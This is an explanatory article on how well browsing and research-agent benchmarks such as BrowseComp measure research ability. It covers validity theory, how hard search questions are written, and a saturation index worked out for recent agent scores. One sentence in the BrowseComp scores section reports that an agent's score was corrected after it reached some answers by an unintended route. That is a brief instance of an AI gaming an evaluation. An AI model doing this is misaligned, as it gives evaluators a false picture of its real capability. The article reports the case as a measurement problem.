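# Benchmark saturation and construct validity in evaluating web-browsing and research agents

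## What are benchmarks for web and research agents supposed to measure?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how well a system performs them. Developers use benchmarks to compare research agents, which are language models that search the web over many steps and return an answer or a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer such agents. People tend to read scores on browsing and research benchmarks as measures of how good an agent is at browsing and research.

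That reading can be wrong because the score may depend on something other than the ability in the benchmark's name, or on only a small part of that ability. Psychologists treat this as a problem of construct validity. The best agents may also all score so near the top that the benchmark cannot distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation.

### How a research agent works

A language model on its own only writes text, so developers make a research agent by wrapping the model in software that can run searches and open web pages. *Deep Research of Deep Research* (Yu, 2026) describes the usual cycle as a loop of thought, action and observation. The software passes the user's question to the model. If the model's output contains a tool request, such as a search query, the software runs it, adds the results to the text so far and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping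 condition is met, and then the user gets the answer.

The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model its tools, manages how much of what the model has read stays in its context, and limits time and cost. The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) starts from an open-source agent with about the simplest scaffold possible. The model wrote one search query, the software opened the top-ranked page, and the model answered from that page. This agent got none of sixty hard test questions right.

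They then rebuilt the scaffold so that the model first lists the constraints in the question (names, dates, places) and turns them into smaller questions. The software searches for each of these several times, because the search engine returned a different ranking on each try, and keeps the pages that come up most often. The model extracts the relevant passages, proposes an answer to the smaller question, rates its confidence and recommends whether to continue. The loop ends when the model has an answer it does not rate as low-confidence, when it recommends stopping, when no smaller questions remain, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or rounds. The rebuilt agent answered six of the sixty questions, which was a record for this question set in 2025 but is very modest by current standards. Benchmark scores still depend on both the model and the scaffold, so a leaderboard that lists only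 the model's name omits part of what produced the score.

### Three kinds of benchmark

A short-answer search benchmark consists of questions that take long searching to answer but have one brief, checkable answer. The best-known example is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers published in 2025. One question, quoted by Allabadi and colleagues, asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor from Tennessee, an immigrant from the Caribbean, and an actor whose father spent over three decades in law enforcement. Many series fit at least one of these clues, but only one fits them all. Grading is easy because the grader only has to compare one title with the answer key.

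In a website-action benchmark, the agent must carry out a task on a website by clicking and typing. WebArena, from 2023, is a standard example and uses working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. A typical task, invented here for illustration, would be to find a customer's latest order in the shop's back office and change only its delivery address. The agent succeeds if the site ends up in the right state.

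A report benchmark requires a long, cited answer to an open question. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 such tasks across 22 fields. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which reuses its grading method, gives the example of researching how the world's wealthiest governments invest. A task like that can't have an answer key, so an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, compares the report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how closely it follows the instructions. A second procedure checks whether the cited pages support the statements attached to them.

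Depending on the test, an agent produces a title, a changed address or an essay. Treating all three as evidence of "research ability" requires some justification.

### Constructs and the validity of scores

The vocabulary for that argument comes from psychological testing. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) defined a construct as an attribute that a tester supposes people have and assumes will show up in their test performance, such as anxiety or the ability to plan experiments. They distinguished construct validation from two easier situations. In the first, the tester only wants to predict an outcome. An employer can use a block-moving test that picks good workers, whether or not moving blocks has anything to do with the job. In the second, the test items are a sample of the thing being measured, as in a typing test for typists. Construct validation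 is needed when neither an outcome nor a set of tasks fully defines the quality being measured, as seems clearly true of research ability.

In their worked example, scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation needs no interpretation if X is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are rival explanations to consider, such as that X measures academic ambition. Further studies can distinguish between the two. X also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Together, these results make ambition an unlikely explanation, though no single correlation rules it out.

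Forty years later, Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined the separate types of validity into one. On this unified view, validity is a judgement of how well evidence and theory support what people conclude from a score and what they do with it, so BrowseComp is neither valid nor invalid by itself. A BrowseComp score may be good evidence that an agent can find obscure facts that someone has published online, but it is weak evidence that the agent would make a good research assistant. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes a rival account, on which validity is a property of the test itself, for example because the ability causes the score, and treats the two accounts as complementary. The focus on interpretation seems more useful for agent benchmarks, if only because people use one score for so many purposes.

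The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this into a procedure in which evaluators write down the steps that lead from a performance to a decision, then look for evidence for each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (2015), a guide for medical educators, lists four steps, which can be applied to a report benchmark. Scoring turns a report into a number, and assumes that the grader rewards good reports. Generalisation extends the result from 100 tasks to other tasks of the same sort. Extrapolation extends it from the test to work that real users want done. Implications covers the step from there to a decision, such as buying the agent or letting it work unsupervised.

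Kane remarked that strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) applies this to AI evaluation, where different groups often produce the evidence for different steps. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) goes further and multiplies the losses. If an evaluation loses 30% of its valid signal in choosing tasks, 20% in simulating users and 25% in grading, then at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, survives. Caban offers this as a heuristic, and it should probably be treated only as one, because the calculation assumes that validity comes in fractions and that the losses are independent, and nobody has shown either. Kane's weaker claim is enough reason to doubt a benchmark if its developers have checked only the grading.

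### Evidence for validity, and threats to it

Content evidence concerns whether the tasks cover the construct. Du and colleagues took 96,147 queries that people had typed into a chatbot with web search, used a language model to pick out the 44,019 that called for deep research, and matched the mix of topics in their benchmark to the mix in that set. This is good evidence about topics but weaker evidence about difficulty, because experts then wrote the benchmark's tasks to test the upper limits of the agents.

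Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent evidence) and agree less with tests of different constructs (discriminant evidence). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of evidence in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by comparing how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as benchmarks with the same label. For safety concepts, benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly. One accuracy measure, presented by its makers as a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In some cases, a shared format such as multiple choice predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

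The study excluded multi-turn tasks, so it did not cover web agents. High agreement between benchmarks with different labels may also arise because reasoning and knowledge improve together as developers build better models. Still, the study shows that a benchmark's label guarantees little about what it measures. Disagreement between tests that should agree is also hard to interpret because, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct.

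Predictive evidence shows whether scores predict a later outcome, such as whether analysts who work with the top-scoring agent make fewer mistakes. For many buyers, this evidence matters most.

Construct underrepresentation, one of the two threats Messick named, means that a test leaves out part of the construct. Coding agents offer a parallel to research agents. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined eight current coding benchmarks and found an explicit statement of the construct for only two. Seven of the eight report the share of tasks passed. Passing tests is evidence that an agent can implement a change, but it does not establish that the agent can understand requirements, design a system or review somebody else's code.

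The other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something outside the construct. Irrelevant difficulty lowers scores, as when students who know the history do badly on a history exam because they read slowly. Scores can also be too high because of irrelevant easiness. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one of them.

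What counts as irrelevant to a score depends on the construct being measured, so it cannot be determined from the test alone. Fluent prose, for example, is part of research ability as a whole but contaminates a measure of search skill. Whether a well-written report deserves extra marks therefore depends on which of the two a benchmark is meant to measure, and its designers often do not specify this. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a survey of AI benchmarks in which more than half used a contested definition of the concept being measured or did not define it at all.

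### The parts of research ability

A usable definition has to break the broad idea into observable parts. One reasonable list is framing the question, finding sources, judging them, combining them, writing, and knowing when to stop. In the task about government investment, framing means deciding whether "wealthiest" refers to total wealth or wealth per head, and whether pension funds count. Finding means getting to the funds' own accounts. Judging means trusting those accounts over a blog post that garbles them. Combining means reconciling figures from different years and currencies. Writing means making the result clear. Knowing when to stop means deciding that more searching would add little, or that one country's figures are not public.

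The table shows how far the usual score on each kind of benchmark reveals each part.

| Part of research ability | Short-answer search | Website action | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | No; the question is fixed | No; the goal is fixed | Partly; the agent chooses scope within a fixed question |
| Finding sources | Indirectly, through the answer | Little; the site is given | Indirectly, through the citations |
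| Judging sources | Indirectly, through the answer | Little | Partly; citation checks test support more than source quality |
| Combining sources | Indirectly; all clues must fit one answer | Little | Yes, in the text |
| Writing | No | No | Yes |
| Knowing when to stop | Indirectly, and rarely when no answer exists | Indirectly, through the final state | Little; gaps and padding may cost marks |

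A benchmark that scores only the final answer measures an agent's ability to find, judge and combine information indirectly, which makes the score hard to interpret. An agent that correctly identifies a television series, for example, may have done all three well enough, or it may have guessed or already known the answer. If it names the wrong series, the score does not show which step failed. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists both BrowseComp and WebArena as covering planning, the development of search questions and web exploration, but not report generation.

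That tally in *Deep Research* (2025) covers what the tasks require of an agent. The two benchmarks' scores provide much less information about how well the agent performs each skill.

Report benchmarks capture more of the research work, but mostly its final product. Du and colleagues grade the final report because they cannot observe the agent's internal reasoning and retrieval. *DEER* (2025), another report benchmark, argues that search benchmarks measure report quality only indirectly. Framing the question gets the least attention. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) observes that even open-ended report tasks fix the question and the criteria in advance, so an agent cannot show that it would have asked a better question. A supervisor might value that ability in a human researcher more than anything else in the table.

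### Reliability

A benchmark score has to be reliable before anyone can interpret it. Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when the run, the grader or the sample of tasks changes. For example, the agent that Allabadi and colleagues rebuilt answered 10% of the sixty test questions but 20% of the sixty questions they had used for development. Tuning on the development questions may explain the gap, but so may chance, because the 95% confidence interval for a score of 10% on sixty questions runs from about 5% to 20%.

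A reliable score can still be misleading if the tasks are skewed. Graders may agree perfectly about how well an agent did on those tasks, but, as Caban notes, they are then agreeing on a distorted signal. High agreement between graders therefore supports only the scoring step in Kane's chain.

### Why saturation and validity are separate questions

A valid test can saturate because the agents have mastered the task. If adults all get full marks on a spelling test for eight-year-olds, the test can't rank them, but their marks are still evidence that they can spell those words.

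An invalid benchmark can stay hard for years, so low scores are weak evidence that a benchmark measures an advanced ability. If a fifth of the entries in an answer key are wrong, an agent that is always correct will score about 80%, and the missing 20% will look like room for improvement. A website that blocks automated visitors has a similar effect. Both are cases of irrelevant difficulty, which makes a benchmark look more demanding than it is.

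Models can also saturate a benchmark without having the skill it is meant to measure. Allabadi and colleagues note that by 2025 language models had reached near-perfect accuracy on two older question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, which is in models' training data, so near-perfect scores could reflect either skill at combining passages or memory, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

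Saturation makes construct validity harder to test. Convergent and discriminant evidence both rely on correlations, which are informative only when scores differ. When the top agents' scores are close together, their order is mostly noise, and comparing it with their order on another test reveals little. This is one reason Desai and colleagues checked each benchmark for saturation before using its rankings. A benchmark is best validated while it still separates the agents people care about. According to *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), current products already score close to the top on much of the first wave of browsing benchmarks.

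## How are hard search questions written, and what do they leave out?

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI designed BrowseComp around questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Few everyday questions have both properties. BrowseComp's writers produced such questions by starting with an answer and working backwards to a question, and several later browsing benchmarks copy this method.

### Working backwards from a fact

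Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* describes how these questions are written. A writer picks a known fact and adds clues until only one answer seems to fit. The writer then checks that simple searches don't turn up the answer and that current models fail to find it. According to InfoQ (2025), those models were GPT-4o with and without browsing, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and an early version of its deep research agent. The writer revises or drops any question that can be solved quickly.

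Weights & Biases also mentions questions that link several people's academic affiliations to a paper from a given period. The writer can look up the paper's authors in minutes, but an agent that has only the affiliations to start from may have to consider thousands of papers. Once it finds the right one, checking is quick.

The difficulty checks also affect what the benchmark measures. A few failed searches show only that the answer is not easy to look up, and a cleverer query might still find it. Requiring models from early 2025 to fail each question ties the difficulty to those models' weaknesses. This check also lets through questions with wrong reference answers, because models will fail those too.

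Showing that a question has only one answer is harder than showing that it is difficult, because the writer knows that one answer fits the clues but can't check every other possible answer. Weights & Biases report that OpenAI encouraged writers to choose familiar topics and combine several conditions, which reduces the risk of a second valid answer. OpenAI later removed 21 of the 1,287 questions because their reference answers were ambiguous or wrong, leaving 1,266. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese benchmark from the same month, uses the same method, and its writers tested each question with three sets of keywords on each of three search engines.

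### A worked example

*Bathys* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2026) gives a small example of an inverted question. The question asks for the release year of a film whose cast included the lead of *Locke* and the actors who played Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the original *Italian Job*.

The solver first identifies the actor each clue describes: Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine. The target film must feature all three. Two clues are not enough, because each pair of actors also shares another film: Hardy and Oldman in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), Hardy and Caine in *Inception* (2010), and Oldman and Caine in *Batman Begins* (2005). Only *The Dark Knight Rises* has all three actors, so the answer is 2012.

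Chen and colleagues generate questions like this automatically to train search agents, and make the pattern a formal requirement. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the three sets of films and t is the target, then C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃ = {t}, and any two of the sets must share films with at least two different release years. An agent that ignores a clue can therefore settle on the answer only by luck. The generator then makes the clues vaguer, for example by replacing a name with a description or an exact date with a range, so that each clue needs its own search. A separate agent looks for other possible answers, but Chen and colleagues claim only that the answer is unique among the candidates their system inspected.

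A solver can research the clues in the film question in any order, but other questions form a chain, where each answer is needed to find the next. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, a public implementation of the test, includes an invented sample about a 1995 film. Two years after the 1998 World Cup, its star married the player who had scored the winning team's last goal. The solver has to identify the player first, then his wife, then the film. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, also requires agents to combine information across several steps or parallel branches. The two types probably test somewhat different things. In a parallel question, the remaining clues can expose a wrong candidate, whereas an early mistake in a chain can misdirect every later search.

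### The human baseline and the grading

OpenAI had its human trainers attempt 1,255 of the questions. Weights & Biases reports that the trainers solved 29.2% within two hours, and that 86.4% of those solutions matched the reference answer. The trainers therefore answered about 25% of the questions they attempted correctly.

The baseline shows what the trainers managed in a couple of hours, and a more patient or specialised searcher might do better. For about 70% of the questions they attempted, nobody but the writer reached an answer, so the evidence that the reference answer is correct and unique comes mainly from the writer.

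Grading is simple by comparison, because an LLM judge just marks each final answer correct or incorrect. The agent also states its confidence in each answer, which lets evaluators calculate a calibration error. If an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be correct. Inspect Evals came close to OpenAI's accuracy figure for GPT-4o without browsing, measuring 0.9% against OpenAI's 0.6%. Its calibration error was 56% against OpenAI's 69%, perhaps because OpenAI had not published its formula and Inspect Evals had to choose one.

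### What BrowseComp's authors claimed

Wei and colleagues compared BrowseComp to programming competitions. Contest problems don't much resemble a programmer's daily work, but someone who solves them can probably program. Similarly, they argued, BrowseComp is an incomplete but useful test of persistence and creativity in finding information. They acknowledged that it does not represent what users ask, because requiring one short answer leaves out long answers and ambiguous requests.

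Hard search questions leave out much of what research involves. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) points out that a writer can make a search question harder just by adding another step. In open-ended research, every subquestion has to serve the overall goal, and the agent has to set the scope of the work. If the scope is too broad, the task never ends, and if it is too narrow, the task becomes a checklist. There may also be more than one good answer, so grading by matching a single reference answer doesn't work.

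### Designs that cover more

Some benchmarks also use checkable answers but cover a wider range of tasks. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), published before BrowseComp, contains 466 questions that are tedious for people but not difficult. Human annotators got 92% right, compared with 15% for GPT-4 with plugins at the time. One question asks how many patients enrolled in a 2018 acne trial according to a US government website. Another supplies a fast-food chain's sales spreadsheet and asks for total food sales without drinks. The questions have three levels, from those needing no more than five steps and one tool to those needing arbitrarily long sequences of actions. Two further annotators answered each question independently, and only 68% of the questions passed without correction or removal.

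GAIA adds files, images and calculation, so its total score is harder to interpret as a measure of browsing, because an agent may search well and still misread a spreadsheet. It still requires a single short answer. Mialon and colleagues concede that some questions seem unnatural because they include so much detail to guarantee one correct answer. A real user would leave out that detail, and a useful assistant would then cite its sources or rely on the most trustworthy one. GAIA does not test this ability because it is hard to grade.

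*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks that are easy but long. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, are based on real user queries, rewritten to remove ambiguity. Each gives the agent a question and the column headings of a table to fill in. One asks for the date, name, country, city and venue of every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. Wong and colleagues dropped any question that a model could answer fully without tools, and any that a person finished in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages.

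This tests thoroughness, which BrowseComp barely measures. But the main score counts a table as a success only if it has no errors, omissions or extra entries. The best system in 2025 succeeded on about 5% of tasks and individual people on about 20%, while accuracy on single items (measured by F1, explained below) approached 80% with enough retries. Much of the gap between the table and item scores comes from the length of the tables. If errors were independent, an agent that filled in 99.9% of cells correctly would get the whole concert table right only about 7% of the time. A strict score makes sense for a user who needs a flawless table, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent can find each fact. The column headings also define much of what the agent has to look for, and the agent doesn't have to draw any conclusions from the table.

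*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google, comes closest to testing whether an agent can determine when a search is complete. Many of its 900 prompts ask for every item that meets several conditions, such as all countries with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%. The agent has to gather items from scattered sources, recognise when two names refer to the same thing, and decide when to stop.

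An agent loses points for stopping too early or for padding the list. Precision (P) is the share of the agent's items that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of the correct items that the agent found. The main score, F1, is 2PR/(P + R). If five countries qualify and an agent lists those five along with five wrong ones, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.5, so its F1 is about 0.67. A stricter measure counts only lists that match the correct answer exactly. At launch, Google's own deep research agent had an F1 of 81.9% but got only 66.1% of the lists exactly right.

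Gupta and colleagues treat stopping as perhaps the most critical of these skills, but many of the prompts probably test it only lightly. The country question specifies World Bank data from 2023, so an agent can go through a finite table and stop at the end. Specifying the source also means the agent doesn't have to judge which source to trust. Their example of a stopping failure looks more like a filtering mistake. GPT-5 Pro had found the right list of botanists in a library's collection but didn't remove those who had held a particular professorship. Because only the final list counts, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, a lucky guess scores as well as careful work.

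### The problem of complete lists

If a prompt doesn't specify a source, the benchmark's list of possible answers may be incomplete. In *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked annotators which radio show hosted by the virtual singer KAF had the most episodes. One annotator concluded that KAF had never hosted a show, another found a short series, and a later audit found several longer ones. An agent that searched better than the annotators would have lost marks for a correct answer.

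Wu and colleagues address this with VERITAS, a benchmark that hides one target in a long list. For example, the agent might have to search Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for the one model from a given publisher whose name produces a particular hash. A hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a text and that gives no clue to the text's meaning. An agent can type ordinary clues, such as a request for a 2003 piano ballad by a given singer, straight into a search engine, but a hash is useless as a search query, so the agent has to list the candidates and test each one.

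This makes the difficulty easy to calculate. If k targets are scattered at random among N items, an agent checking items one at a time needs to check k(N + 1)/(k + 1) of them on average to find every target. For one target, that is about half the list. An agent that can check only T items finds all the targets with a probability of roughly (T/N)ᵏ. With 200 items and time to check 50, the probability is 25% for one target and about 6% for two.

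VERITAS solves the grading problem, but it weakens the test of whether an agent can decide when to stop searching. A matching hash confirms that the agent has found the single target, whereas someone compiling a list of clinical trials gets no signal that the list is complete.

### Is an artificial puzzle a fair proxy?

The case for BrowseComp is that finding an obscure fact takes skills that real research also needs, such as rewording queries, abandoning dead ends and checking candidates against evidence. The failures of OpenAI's deep research agent provide some support for this. Weights & Biases report that the agent never solved some questions in 64 attempts, but could find supporting evidence for most of them once it had the answer. This suggests that the agent struggled mainly with searching, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

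The same result also fits a less favourable explanation. In *GISA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that questions written by working backwards from an answer often differ from what people want to know, and that some may have no natural route from the clues to the answer. Being able to confirm an answer doesn't show that such a route exists. The comparison with programming contests is also weaker if developers train agents on this one question format, as Chen and colleagues do with generated questions, because scores could then rise faster than the agents' general ability to search.

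It is uncertain how rare such questions are in practice. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to a research search service in the second half of 2025. In a sample of one million, only 0.37% closely resembled a question from any of four benchmarks, which included GAIA but not BrowseComp. This is weak evidence about users because the queries came from agents, and an agent working through GAIA would send short queries that look little like the original questions. Session length is stronger evidence. Over 90% of sessions with more than one query had ten steps or fewer, so very long searches were uncommon, although limits in the agents' scaffolds may partly explain that. About 89% of the sessions classified by purpose were searches for facts, which gives some support to short-answer tests.

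People's requests look more varied than benchmark questions. Du and colleagues' filter classed about 46% of queries to a search chatbot as needing analysis and a report. *MiroEval* (2026) describes 100 research queries, 65 of them modelled on real use. The most common types were decisions and recommendations (17), comparisons (16), and listing or verifying facts (15). BrowseComp is closest to the last type, whereas a good recommendation also depends on priorities that differ between users.

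Zhu and colleagues tried to get closer to real needs by starting from questions. Their annotators browsed news sites and encyclopaedias, noted what they became curious about, and turned the notes into 373 tasks. They also recorded a complete human search for each task, which shows that a person can reach the answer from the question. But automatic grading still shaped the tasks. One annotator's curiosity about martial law in South Korea became a request for a table of all the country's presidents, showing whether each had declared it. About two-thirds of the final tasks ask for a table, with the columns and sort order fixed in advance.

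## How quickly do these benchmarks saturate?

BrowseComp includes only questions that the models of early 2025 failed to answer. By autumn 2026, the best agents answered more than 90% of them correctly. But a high score alone does not show that a benchmark is saturated. BrowseComp's 1,266 questions may still be enough to distinguish an agent that gets 90% right from one that gets 93%, and errors in the answer key may prevent any agent from scoring 100%.

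### Defining saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. For example, if the five best models all score about 30% on a test, it can't be used to rank them today, but it may become informative again once someone builds a better kind of model. The definition doesn't use human scores, because two models can both outperform people and still differ measurably from each other.

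To measure how tightly the top models cluster, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in their scores. If a model scores s, the standard error of that score is roughly

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n_eff)

where n_eff is the effective number of questions. By default, they set n_eff to the square root of the actual number, n. The standard error is about how far the score would typically move if the test contained a different sample of similar questions. The gap between the top score s₁ and the fifth score s₅ then has a standard error of √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²). Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the saturation index is

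S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to its standard error. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37. A gap of 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, which means a gap of no more than about 0.6 standard errors, and very high when S is at least 0.9.

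Akhtar and colleagues' formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling instead of a separate estimate, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. Without other evidence about how high a score could go, a high S could therefore indicate either saturation or stagnation.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to benchmarks of different types. Mathematics benchmarks with a high S had top scores close to 100%. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets, also had a high S, but their top scores were well below 100%. Majumdar attributes this to some questions being ambiguous, with right answers that depend on information the question leaves out. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The finding fits poorly with Allabadi and colleagues' remark that models had reached near-perfect accuracy on Natural Questions,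 although different scoring rules might explain the discrepancy.

### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring rules, sustained use and reasonably current leaderboards, and added others to cover more languages and formats. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

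Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant on its own. S was at least 0.7 for 42.9% of benchmarks released within the previous two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old. When Akhtar and colleagues put many properties into one regression, age and the number of questions were the most consistently associated with S. They found that citation counts added little after accounting for age, and that neither open-ended answers nor private test sets made a clear difference. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of a similar age.

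The result for size follows partly from the formula for S, which includes the number of questions. If two benchmarks have the same scores, the one with more questions gets the lower S. The advice to write more questions still holds for the same reason, but the association does not show that large benchmarks are harder to master.

The age result comes from a single snapshot, so it is weak evidence about speed. Developers may stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates, and the sample excluded benchmarks without a current leaderboard. That would make old benchmarks look less saturated than they are. The most useful evidence about speed is probably that over 40% of young benchmarks were in the high range within two years.

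### BrowseComp's scores since April 2025

OpenAI's deep research agent scored 51.5% on BrowseComp when the benchmark appeared, far above GPT-4o. Wizwand's compilation of published results, *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, lists that score along with 68.9% for ChatGPT agent, a later OpenAI product. R&D World (2026) collected figures for the first half of 2026 from Anthropic's and OpenAI's release documents. Steel.dev's leaderboard for web agents links each later score to the developer's announcement. The most recent score comes from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

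The table follows the top of the range. All the 2026 scores are for a single agent.

| Date | Agent | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 51.5% | Wizwand |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 68.9% | Wizwand |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 87.9% | R&D World |
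| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | R&D World |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | OpenAI |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | OpenAI |

The best agent's error rate fell from 48.5% to 8.5% in about a year and a half, halving roughly every seven months. This rate is approximate because developers gave their agents different tools and budgets. Anthropic also tested teams of agents working together, and Mythos 5 answered 93.3% of questions correctly that way.

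Only a few questions now separate the top models. GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 0.3 percentage points, or about four questions. Anthropic once made a correction nearly that large, lowering Opus 4.6's score from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers that the agent had reached by an unintended route.

Developers have begun to differ on whether BrowseComp is worth reporting. OpenAI still gives a BrowseComp score for GPT-6 Astra. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a newer model, leaves BrowseComp out of its results table and uses a search benchmark called WANDR instead. WANDR separates Anthropic's models well. Fable 5.2 scores 82.1%, Opus 5.5 72.3% and Fable 5.1 68.7%. But the table has no WANDR score for GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, so buyers can see that Anthropic's agents have improved at search but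 can't use the table to compare them with their main competitors.

Scores on other short-answer benchmarks have risen at different speeds. In *FINEVERIFY*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on four of them. In a single attempt, it got 89% of GAIA's search-only questions right, whereas GPT-4 with plugins got 15% on the whole of GAIA in 2023. It also got 84% on a sample from DeepSearchQA, which Google released only in December 2025. Google's own agent already did well on DeepSearchQA at launch, which left little room for improvement. On xbench-DeepSearch, Gemini 3 Flash got 56%.

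### Working out the index for BrowseComp

Developers' best published single-agent scores include 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 91.2% for Kimi K3, 90.8% for Opus 5, 90.4% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.0% for Mythos 5. If these are the top five, the gap between first and fifth is 3.5 points.

With the default setting, n_eff is √1,266, or about 36. The standard error of the gap is √((0.915 × 0.085 + 0.880 × 0.120) / 35.6), which is 0.072, or 7.2 points. Dividing the 3.5-point gap by this standard error gives R = 0.49. S is then exp(−0.49²) = 0.79, which means BrowseComp is highly saturated by this measure.

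If n_eff is instead the real number of questions and the scores stay the same, the standard error shrinks to 1.2 points. R rises to 2.9 and S falls to about 0.0002, which puts BrowseComp in the lowest of the five saturation bands.

The choice of the fifth model matters almost as much. OpenAI's table has no BrowseComp score for Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, and either might well belong in the top five. The table below shows the index for the published scores, for the four leaders alone, and for a hypothetical top five with closer scores.

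| Models compared | Gap | S if n_eff = √n | S if n_eff = n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published top five (91.5% to 88.0%) | 3.5 points | 0.79 | 0.0002 |
| First four only (91.5% to 90.4%) | 1.1 points | 0.97 | 0.39 |
| Invented top five (92.5% to 91.2%) | 1.3 points | 0.96 | 0.24 |

Akhtar and colleagues used the square root because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the true sizes, the largest would have looked unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The square root makes benchmarks of very different sizes easier to compare, but it does not estimate how much information BrowseComp contains. If BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are treated as 36, the fifth model would have to score below about 75% for its gap with a leader at 91.5% to be statistically significant. With all 1,266 questions, a gap of about 2.3 points is enough.

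Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice affects their results. The two settings ranked the benchmarks similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same band. They report that most of the others moved to a neighbouring band, so BrowseComp's drop from high to very low is unusually large. The index is thus better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for declaring any one of them saturated. The count of 29 out of 60 would almost certainly be smaller with the true number of questions, because using it can only lower S.

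The true number of questions is the more sensible choice for deciding whether BrowseComp can still rank agents. With that number, the test still separates the four leaders from Mythos 5 but can't rank the four, because a 1.1-point difference is about one standard error. This result is more plausible than either 0.79 or 0.0002.

The formula treats the scores as if they came from separate samples, but every agent answers the same questions. Strong agents probably fail many of the same questions, and only the questions that one agent gets right and another gets wrong help to tell them apart. Comparing agents question by question would therefore detect smaller differences than the formula suggests, but it requires each agent's result on each question, and the launch tables contain only totals.

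Frequent releases can also narrow the spread of the top five scores without making the test any easier. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1. If two such closely related models are both in the top five, their similar scores are weak evidence of whether the benchmark can separate agents that differ substantially.

### How high could a correct agent score?

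The definition also requires an estimate of the ceiling. GPT-6 Astra misses 8.5% of BrowseComp, or about 108 questions. Some of those are hard, and some may have flawed answer keys that cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

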